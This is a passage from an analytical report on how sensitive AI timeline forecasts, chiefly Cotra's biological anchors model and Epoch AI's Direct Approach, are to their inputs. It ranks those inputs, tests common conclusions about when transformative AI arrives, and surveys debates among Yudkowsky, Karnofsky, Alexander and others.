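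The approach assumes that a model is as good at a task as a person if nobody can tell its work from the person's. Epoch AI chose scientific writing as the task because software that automates science would probably be transformative. Its threshold is between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens (an 80% range), in line with the length of a research paper. Human judges need more text than an ideal statistical judge, about 53 times as much by Epoch AI's guess.

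At central values, a human judge who needs 21,000 tokens corresponds to an ideal judge who needs about 400. If the ideal judge starts at even odds and has to reach 90% confidence, the excess error must fall to about 0.0055 per token, which takes roughly 10³⁴ FLOP (own arithmetic). Epoch AI treats such a figure as an upper bound, since AI might transform science without imitating scientists perfectly. It therefore multiplies the distance above 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by five sevenths, which lowers the requirement to about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

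That is close to Cotra's short-horizon anchor. With all of Cotra's growth rates unchanged, the hand calculation gives 2038 for 3 × 10³¹ FLOP and 2047 for the full upper bound. The five-sevenths adjustment alone brings the forecast forward by about nine years, and it is as much a judgement as Cotra's efficiency multiplier.

Replacing the anchors doesn't make the requirement much more certain, either. With Epoch AI's values for α and β, the excess error falls so slowly that a tenfold longer threshold raises the upper bound by 6.5 OOM, or 4.6 OOM after the adjustment. A tenfold longer horizon adds only one OOM in Cotra's formula. Combining Epoch AI's ranges for the threshold and the judges' slowness gives an 80% range of about 13 OOM for the adjusted requirement (own arithmetic). Epoch AI then reduces the probability of low values, because runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced TAI.

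In 2024, Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested both guesses in the calculator and found the median fairly sensitive to each. Convergence Analysis said in a later comment that reasonable changes to such untested inputs had made the median a few decades later. This made the gap of roughly two decades between the default medians of the Direct Approach and Cotra's model less striking.

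The default date has also moved earlier. Hadshar recorded 2036 in 2023, Convergence Analysis found 2033 in May 2024, and Epoch AI's page now shows 2029, with a 57% probability of TAI by 2030. In October 2023 Epoch AI adopted faster growth in spending and faster algorithmic progress, which would make the date earlier. It also fixed an error that had produced extremely low requirements in some runs, and stopped assuming that TAI arrives this century. Both of these changes would make the date later, so the faster growth is the most likely reason it moved earlier.

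Using the tournament's forecasts for spending and algorithms moves the median from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' numbers and to 2052 with the experts'. Hadshar found that growth in spending made the biggest difference, closely followed by the rate of algorithmic progress. In Cotra's model, the superforecasters' forecasts had given about 2090, but that calculation also replaced the hardware prices.

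### Stacking favourable values

Several of these recalculations include a run that sets every uncertain input to a favourable value, or every one to an unfavourable value. In his aggressive scenario, for example, Crox assumes that 2024 systems could already automate 10% of research tasks, narrows the remaining gap and lets growth continue without slowing. Full automation then arrives by the end of 2026. His conservative scenario reverses all three choices and puts full automation in 2035.

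How wide such a range should be depends on whether the errors in the inputs are related. Suppose that n inputs each have a favourable value worth s OOM. Setting them all to that value moves the forecast by n × s. If the errors are roughly normal and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the combined shift that is as unlikely as one favourable value on its own is:

shift = s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

The next table applies this to five inputs worth 0.6 OOM each, or three OOM together. The years come from the hand calculation, which has a baseline of 2052.

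| Correlation between errors | Combined shift | Early end | Late end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.3 OOM | 2046 | 2060 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 OOM | 2042 | 2067 |
| 1 (stacking is correct) | 3 OOM | 2040 | 2072 |

If the errors in the inputs are independent, they partly cancel, because some inputs will turn out better than expected and others worse. The range is then 14 years, but stacking widens it to 32. If all the errors have the same cause, none of them cancel and the stacked range is right.

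The growth rates probably share a cause. Investment in AI pays for bigger training runs, chip development and researchers, so a boom would speed up all three and a slump would slow them down. Davidson's model includes this link, and Crox slows algorithmic progress whenever he slows the growth of computation. It is therefore reasonable to raise or lower the growth rates together. But the brain's computing speed doesn't depend on how much investors spend, so a run that combines the lowest brain estimate with the fastest growth in everything else describes a much less likely case than either assumption alone.

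## Ranking the inputs and judging which conclusions are robust

A fair ranking must account for both how much the forecast changes with each input and how uncertain that input is, so the ranking below uses a range for each input that an informed person could defend. Years and probabilities in this section are this report's own calculations unless a source is named.

### The ranking and how it changes

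The swing in the table is the number of years between the earliest and latest medians over the stated range. The last column gives the swing between halving the input and doubling it, regardless of how much is known about it.

| Input | Plausible range | Years earlier | Years later | Swing | Swing if halved and doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's computing speed | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 11–12 | 21 | about 32 | 5 |
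| Horizon length | short class only to long class only | 12 | 17 | 29 | 3 |
| Weight on the evolution anchor | 0 to 57% | 4 | 20 | 24 | 6 |
| Algorithmic progress, no ceilings | 1.26x to 10x a year | 20 | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| Efficiency multiplier | 1 to 100 | 7 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Price halving time | 2.07 to 4.1 years | 3 | 11 | 14 | 27 |
| Probability that every anchor is too low | 0 to 25% | 3 | 9 | 12 | 7 |
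| Spending doubling time | 1 to 8.4 years | 0 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Spending ceiling | 0.1% to 10% of output | 4 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Algorithmic progress, ceilings kept | 1.26x to 10x a year | 2 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | $35 million to $10 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plausible-range figures for the brain, the horizon, the evolution weight and the multiplier come from the stand-in for the full model, which has a baseline median of 2050. The other figures use a baseline median of 2052. The 57% weight on evolution reflects the most extreme view Cotra can imagine someone defending, which puts a combined third of the weight on the long-horizon anchor and all anchors requiring less compute, and leaves the residual at 10%.

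When each input varies over its plausible range, the brain's computing speed and the horizon length move the forecast most, and the price halving time ranks sixth. If the analyst instead halves and doubles every input, the price halving time ranks first by a wide margin and the horizon length falls to the lower half of the table. This is because doubling the horizon adds 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOM) to the requirement once, while doubling a halving time slows progress in every year of the forecast.

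The price halving time also falls to tenth of twelve if you trust only the trends that Epoch AI measured, which range from 2.07 to 2.95 years. That excludes the upper end of 4.1 years, which comes from the forecasting tournament, and shrinks the swing to five years.

Algorithmic progress appears twice because its rank depends on whether Cotra's ceilings stay in place.

The hardware plateau isn't in the table because its swing depends almost entirely on where its range ends. The table's rows overlap, so you can't add their swings together. For example, the brain estimate and the multiplier both act through the model's running speed, so raising both to account for the brain's complexity would count that complexity twice.

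### What changing one input at a time misses

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* includes a sensitivity analysis of his own model. He varies one parameter at a time, keeps the rest at their defaults, and records the date of AGI and the speed of takeoff, measured mostly as the time from 20% to full automation. He weights tasks by what people earned doing them in 2020, and counts a task as readily automatable if the necessary engineering would be profitable and take less than a year.

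A reviewer objects in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that this procedure can mislead, because it measures each parameter's effect only with the others at their defaults, and the effect may be much larger when the others change. The reviewer asks Davidson to average each parameter's effect over many values of the others, to do the same for pairs of parameters, and to report how strongly each parameter correlates with the outputs across random runs of the model.

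Cotra's model shows why the reviewer's proposal would help. Raising algorithmic progress to 3x a year brings the hand-calculated median forward by two years with the ceilings in place and 15 years without them. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected shift is eight or nine years, over four times the two-year shift found by changing one input at a time. Removing the ceilings doesn't change the median at the baseline rate of progress, so 13 of the 15 years come from the interaction between the two inputs.

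The reviewer thinks the most important input to Davidson's model is probably the effective FLOP gap, the extra computation needed to go from 20% to full automation. A smaller gap makes takeoff faster but AGI later, which the reviewer found so counterintuitive that they wanted Davidson to point it out wherever it came up. Anyone ranking the inputs therefore needs to state which output the ranking is for and in which direction each input moves it.

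The ranking leaves out settings that an analyst has switched off. Developers can partly make up for a smaller training run by letting the finished model compute for longer on each task. Davidson's model had an option for this trade-off that was off by default, although the reviewer thought that developers would certainly use it and that the outputs were very sensitive to it. In the reviewer's own analysis, the extra computation per task could replace up to about three OOM of training computation. Cotra's model has no such input. If her training requirement were reduced by the full three OOM, the hand-calculated median would be 2040, a larger shift towards an early date than most inputs in the ranking produce.

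The reviewer also objects to the way the model multiplies hardware and software progress together, again citing the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTM networks. In the cited experiments, the compute an LSTM needed to match a Transformer grew as the Transformer's compute to the power of 1.18, measured from the point where the two performed equally. Between 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP, a span of 12 OOM, the extra 0.18 in the exponent increases the Transformer's advantage by a factor of about 150. Cotra's 2020 baseline already includes the Transformer, but another architecture with the same property would reduce the compute needed by about two more OOM than a test at today's scale suggested. That would make the median roughly nine years earlier, and the current inputs have no natural place to include this effect.

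### Growth rates as single numbers

Hobbhahn objects that fixed halving times make the forecast overconfident. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests that if Cotra had used distributions for the halving times, as she did for the training requirement, a formal sensitivity analysis could have identified them as crucial and given very early AGI a higher probability.

A simplified version of the forecast gives an idea of how much a fixed rate can hide. The wait is the gap divided by the rate, so if errors in the two are independent:

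Var(ln wait) = Var(ln gap) + Var(ln rate)

Suppose the gap is about 9 OOM with a standard deviation of 3, and the rate is 0.33 OOM a year, with about a two-thirds chance that the true rate is within a factor of 1.5 of that (0.22 to 0.50). The gap then contributes roughly (3/9)² = 0.11 to the variance in the logarithm of the wait, and the rate contributes (ln 1.5)² = 0.16. The rate accounts for about 60% of the total, and an analyst who enters it as a single number omits all of that variance.

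| Simplified forecast from 2025 | Rate fixed | Rate uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% year | 2043 | 2039 |
| Median year | 2052 | 2052 |
| 90% year | 2066 | 2078 |
| Probability by 2040 | 4% | 13% |

These figures ignore the ceilings and treat both quantities as lognormal. The median stays at 2052 because the true rate is as likely to be above the best guess as below it. If the gap's distribution is symmetric in OOM instead, the median moves earlier by less than a year. The tails change much more, and the probability of transformative AI by 2040 more than triples. Someone who looked only at the median would therefore miss most of the effect of uncertainty about the rate.

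The 60% figure depends on how uncertain the gap is. In the stand-in, Cotra's combined distribution has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, so the same uncertainty about the rate would account for only about a third of the variance. Hobbhahn is right that the published curve is too narrow, but most of the uncertainty in the full forecast probably still comes from the requirement.

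The effect of an error in the rate also depends on how long the error lasts. If progress varied independently from year to year, most of the variation would cancel over 27 years. The calculation above assumes that a rate that starts out higher than expected stays higher. That seems reasonable for an error in measuring algorithmic progress, but less so for an investment boom that might end after five years.

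Alexander's suggestion would also require varying the ceilings. If Cotra's ceilings stayed fixed, even a wide distribution for algorithmic progress would barely change the median. The analysis would have shown that the early tail was too thin, but it could easily have missed the 15-year effect that algorithms turned out to have.

### Testing three conclusions

People usually take three conclusions from the forecast: the median is near 2050, there is a substantial chance of transformative AI (TAI) by the mid-2030s, and TAI is more likely than not this century. The next table shows how the two probability claims are affected by changing the stand-in one item at a time.

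| Change | Probability by 2036 | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 76% |
| Brain's speed of 10¹³ FLOP per second | 44% | 84% |
| Brain's speed of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 9% | 60% |
| Short horizon only | 42% | 87% |
| Long horizon only | 4% | 65% |
| 57% on the evolution anchor | 10% | 60% |
| Algorithms improve 3x a year, no ceilings | 48% | 90% |
| Price halving time of 4.1 years | 20% | 72% |
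| Spending doubles every 8.4 years | 16% | 73% |
| Residual of 25% | 19% | 64% |

The stand-in's 23% by 2036 is higher than the published 18%, partly because it leaves out Cotra's cut at the low end. The other figures for 2036 are probably too high as well.

The median near 2050 isn't robust. Five of the twelve rows in the ranking can each move it by more than ten years alone, and the published recalculations, which change several inputs together, run from 2028 to about 2090. Some disputes that sound important have little effect on it, such as how much the largest run cost in 2025, or whether to drop the highest and lowest anchors together. But a reader with no firm view on the brain's computing speed or the horizon length has little reason to prefer 2050 to 2040 or 2065. Alexander, writing in 2026, thinks a date around the 2050s is no longer plausible.

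The claim of a substantial chance by the mid-2030s holds up better, if "substantial" means at least 10%. The chance falls clearly below that for someone who is confident that training needs horizons of months or years, or who thinks the brain computes a hundred times faster than Cotra estimates. It is also below 10% with the tournament's median inputs, which give about 8% by 2036 if the published probability rises steadily between 2030 and 2050. Otherwise the claim holds, but the chance ranges from 4% to 48% in the table, so "substantial" is about as precise as anyone can be. Events since 2020 suggest the published figure was too low. Alexander notes that the model gave less than a 10% chance of timelines as short as today's median forecast.

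The most robust of the three conclusions is that TAI is more likely than not this century. The probability stays at 60% or more in every row of the table, including those that delay the median by 20 years. To get below 50%, a reader has to doubt something more basic. The published model gives 34% with no further hardware progress. The stand-in gives 35% if the weight that a sceptic takes off the lower-compute anchors goes to the residual instead of the evolution anchor. Combining pessimistic values can also bring the probability below 50%, and the tournament's most conservative inputs gave 31%.

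All of these are probabilities that the computation becomes affordable. Suppose TAI could arrive only through the kind of training run that Cotra prices. If the run has a 78% chance of being affordable by 2100, TAI is more likely than not by that date only if developers would have at least a 64% chance of making an affordable run work by then. Someone who expects data or training environments to be a lasting obstacle could therefore reject the conclusion without changing any of the inputs.

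### Bounding the date

Karnofsky accepts most criticisms of the model and still finds it useful. He doubts that anyone will build TAI through one enormous run of trial and error. He expects narrower systems to spread through the economy, bring in data and money, and gradually take on more of the work, until some combination automates enough of science to be transformative. He also agrees that computation is probably not the only obstacle. Unlike a climate model, which is meant to include every major factor and estimate a temperature, this forecast leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter. So he uses it to decide which probabilities are hard to defend.

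| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he can sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three to 90% |

He reasons that by 2060 developers will be able to afford training runs about as large as anyone can imagine needing, and will have had 40 years to work on the other obstacles. He thinks enough computation might be available by 2036, but 15 years may be too short to assemble the data and training environments.

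Karnofsky's ranges fit the sensitivity results fairly well. All the probabilities for 2100 in the test fall inside his range, as do all but two of those for 2036. His ranges are wide, but the model could support little more precision.

Cotra's report, which Karnofsky quotes in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, explains the reasoning behind the bound. The model estimates the cost of one particular route to TAI. Once that route is affordable, somebody can take it or any cheaper route, including one unrelated to present-day machine learning. The probability of TAI by any route should therefore be at least as high as the probability by this one, which makes the model's date a soft upper limit.

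Cotra and Karnofsky both then adjust in the other direction. Cotra treats her numbers as a rough central estimate, after weighing what she calls a large cloud of considerations. Karnofsky lowers his probabilities because he thinks such a dramatic claim carries a burden of proof, and he gives 50% for 2060 where the model gives nearly 60%. This slightly weakens the argument that the model gives a lower limit on the probability, because someone who accepted its inputs should then end up above its curve. The reasons for ending up below it are judgements that no sensitivity analysis can test.

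### Does the flexibility make the method empty?

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticized the method in a 2021 essay, which Karnofsky's reply quotes at length. His main objection is that the first AGI might use computation so differently that the model's quantities, such as the number of parameters or the data each one needs, would be the wrong things to estimate. He compares Cotra with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. Yudkowsky argues that even if Moravec was right about the biology, he had no way of knowing what a given amount of computation would produce.

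Yudkowsky applies the same objection to the upper limit. The limit holds only if the compute-intensive route would work, and he suspected it wouldn't. He expected the GPT architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thinks something close to that architecture would probably work, given decades of further innovation. The evidence since then supports Karnofsky's view on this point. Alexander writes that the scaling laws have mostly held, and that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared.

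Yudkowsky also suspects that the flexible inputs explain the report's forecast. He cites Platt's Law, a half-joking rule that forecasts always put strong AI 30 years away, and wonders what "tunable underdetermined parameters" let a 2020 report arrive at 2050. Karnofsky replies that past forecasts don't follow the rule closely. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew several people who had read the same report but whose medians were 15 years or less. His reply counters the charge that the model always gives 30 years, but it also shows how much freedom users have in setting the inputs.

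The argument came up again in December 2025, in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a LessWrong post by Yudkowsky. Kokotajlo recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet around the time it came out, changing each parameter to what he thought was right, and getting a median of about 2030. Another participant answered that if the same method can give 2030 as easily as 2050, users should admit that they start with an intuition and then look for parameters to match it. Kokotajlo thought that the model had mostly changed his intuitions rather than the reverse, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

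The ranking gives the critic considerable support. Apart from algorithmic progress, the inputs with the five largest swings all determine how much training compute is required, and nobody has measured any of them directly. The inputs backed by data, such as chip prices and the cost of training runs, mostly rank lower.

But a user who chooses a year still makes claims that can turn out false. With Cotra's growth rates, a median of 2030 implies a requirement of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At the growth rate Alexander reports, 10.7x a year from GPT-3 onwards, effective compute passed that level before 2026 without producing TAI, so that way of getting 2030 now looks ruled out. With Alexander's rate, 2030 instead implies a requirement of about 2 × 10³³ FLOP, which is close to the genome anchor and hasn't been ruled out. Someone who predicts 2030 from intuition alone makes no claim about computation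 that anyone could check in 2026.

Some arguments about which input matters most also arise because people hold different inputs fixed. A commenter on the tournament study called the distribution of training requirements by far the most important input, because changing it alone brought the median to about 2030. Another replied that for anyone who accepts Cotra's distribution, the tournament's growth rates still move the median from about 2050 to about 2090. Both claims are correct given what each commenter believes about the other inputs.

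It is harder to settle whether Cotra chose the original values honestly. In the comments on Alexander's 2026 essay, a reader suspected that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the result respectable. A defender replied that she had little room to choose because she had only one suitable study of algorithmic progress. The reader answered that her 2022 update contains about five changes that shorten her timelines, and that simply raising the rate of algorithmic progress isn't one of them. So a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date in 2020. Cotra therefore had some freedom in choosing the values, but we can't tell from this whether social pressure influenced her choices.

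### The reply to Alexander

Alexander's essay partly defends the method. He thinks it addressed the right question, measured progress in the right units and failed mainly on one parameter. A critic who replied to him on LessWrong in 2026 thinks this assessment is too lenient, and objects to the averaging in particular.

The critic says rough estimates of this kind work when each guess is roughly right. If someone multiplies five quantities that are each off by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by less than a factor of five. Averaging several estimates can reduce the noise further. Neither cancellation nor averaging helps if the method that produces the guesses isn't grounded in reality. The critic's example is the evolution anchor, which comes mostly from counting the computation in nematodes. In the critic's view, keeping such a number gives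 readers a reason to distrust the analyst's other numbers, even if an equally odd number at the other end cancels it out.

The arithmetic partly supports this. Cotra's guesses are uncertain by much more than a factor of two. If the brain's speed and the multiplier, both of which the formula raises to the power 1.8, each have an uncertainty of one OOM, and every horizon across eight OOM is equally likely, the combined standard deviation is about 3.4 OOM, or a factor of 2,500. An error of that size could put the hand-calculated median anywhere from 2039 to 2075.

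The complaint about the nematodes is weaker as a criticism of the forecast, because the evolution anchor has 10% of the weight and dropping it moves the median by about four years. The complaint may be relevant to how Cotra chose her anchors, but a reader can judge the brain estimate on its own evidence.

The critic also disputes Alexander's claim that no paradigm shift has occurred. Since 2024, developers have gained a lot by letting models reason for longer before they answer. The critic estimates that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while earlier generations each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander considers this change too small to count on a scale of 12 orders of magnitude. A commenter agreed, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.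 If developers can trade training for reasoning over as much as three orders of magnitude, as Davidson's reviewer calculated, the effect is large enough to matter for the date, but it doesn't make the model's framework useless.

Yudkowsky holds that no method available in 2020 justified a date. He summed up his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know", adding that if she insisted on a direction for her error, her timelines were too long. Judging by current expectations, he was right about the direction, but a funder or a government can't work out from the direction alone how much probability to put on 2036.

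A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2025 post defends the biological anchors as a bad way to predict timelines, but better than any other. The commenter worries most about the efficiency multiplier, because it assumes that human technology trails nature by about the same factor in very different fields, and the evidence for that is one eight-page document. To test the assumption, a researcher could decide in advance which measures count, compare many more artifacts with their natural counterparts, and repeat the comparison with the technology of 1950 and 2000. If the factor is similar across fields, it should also have shrunk at a similar rate in each. The multiplier has a swing of 17 years in the ranking, and a small team could do the work the commenter describes without waiting for better AI.
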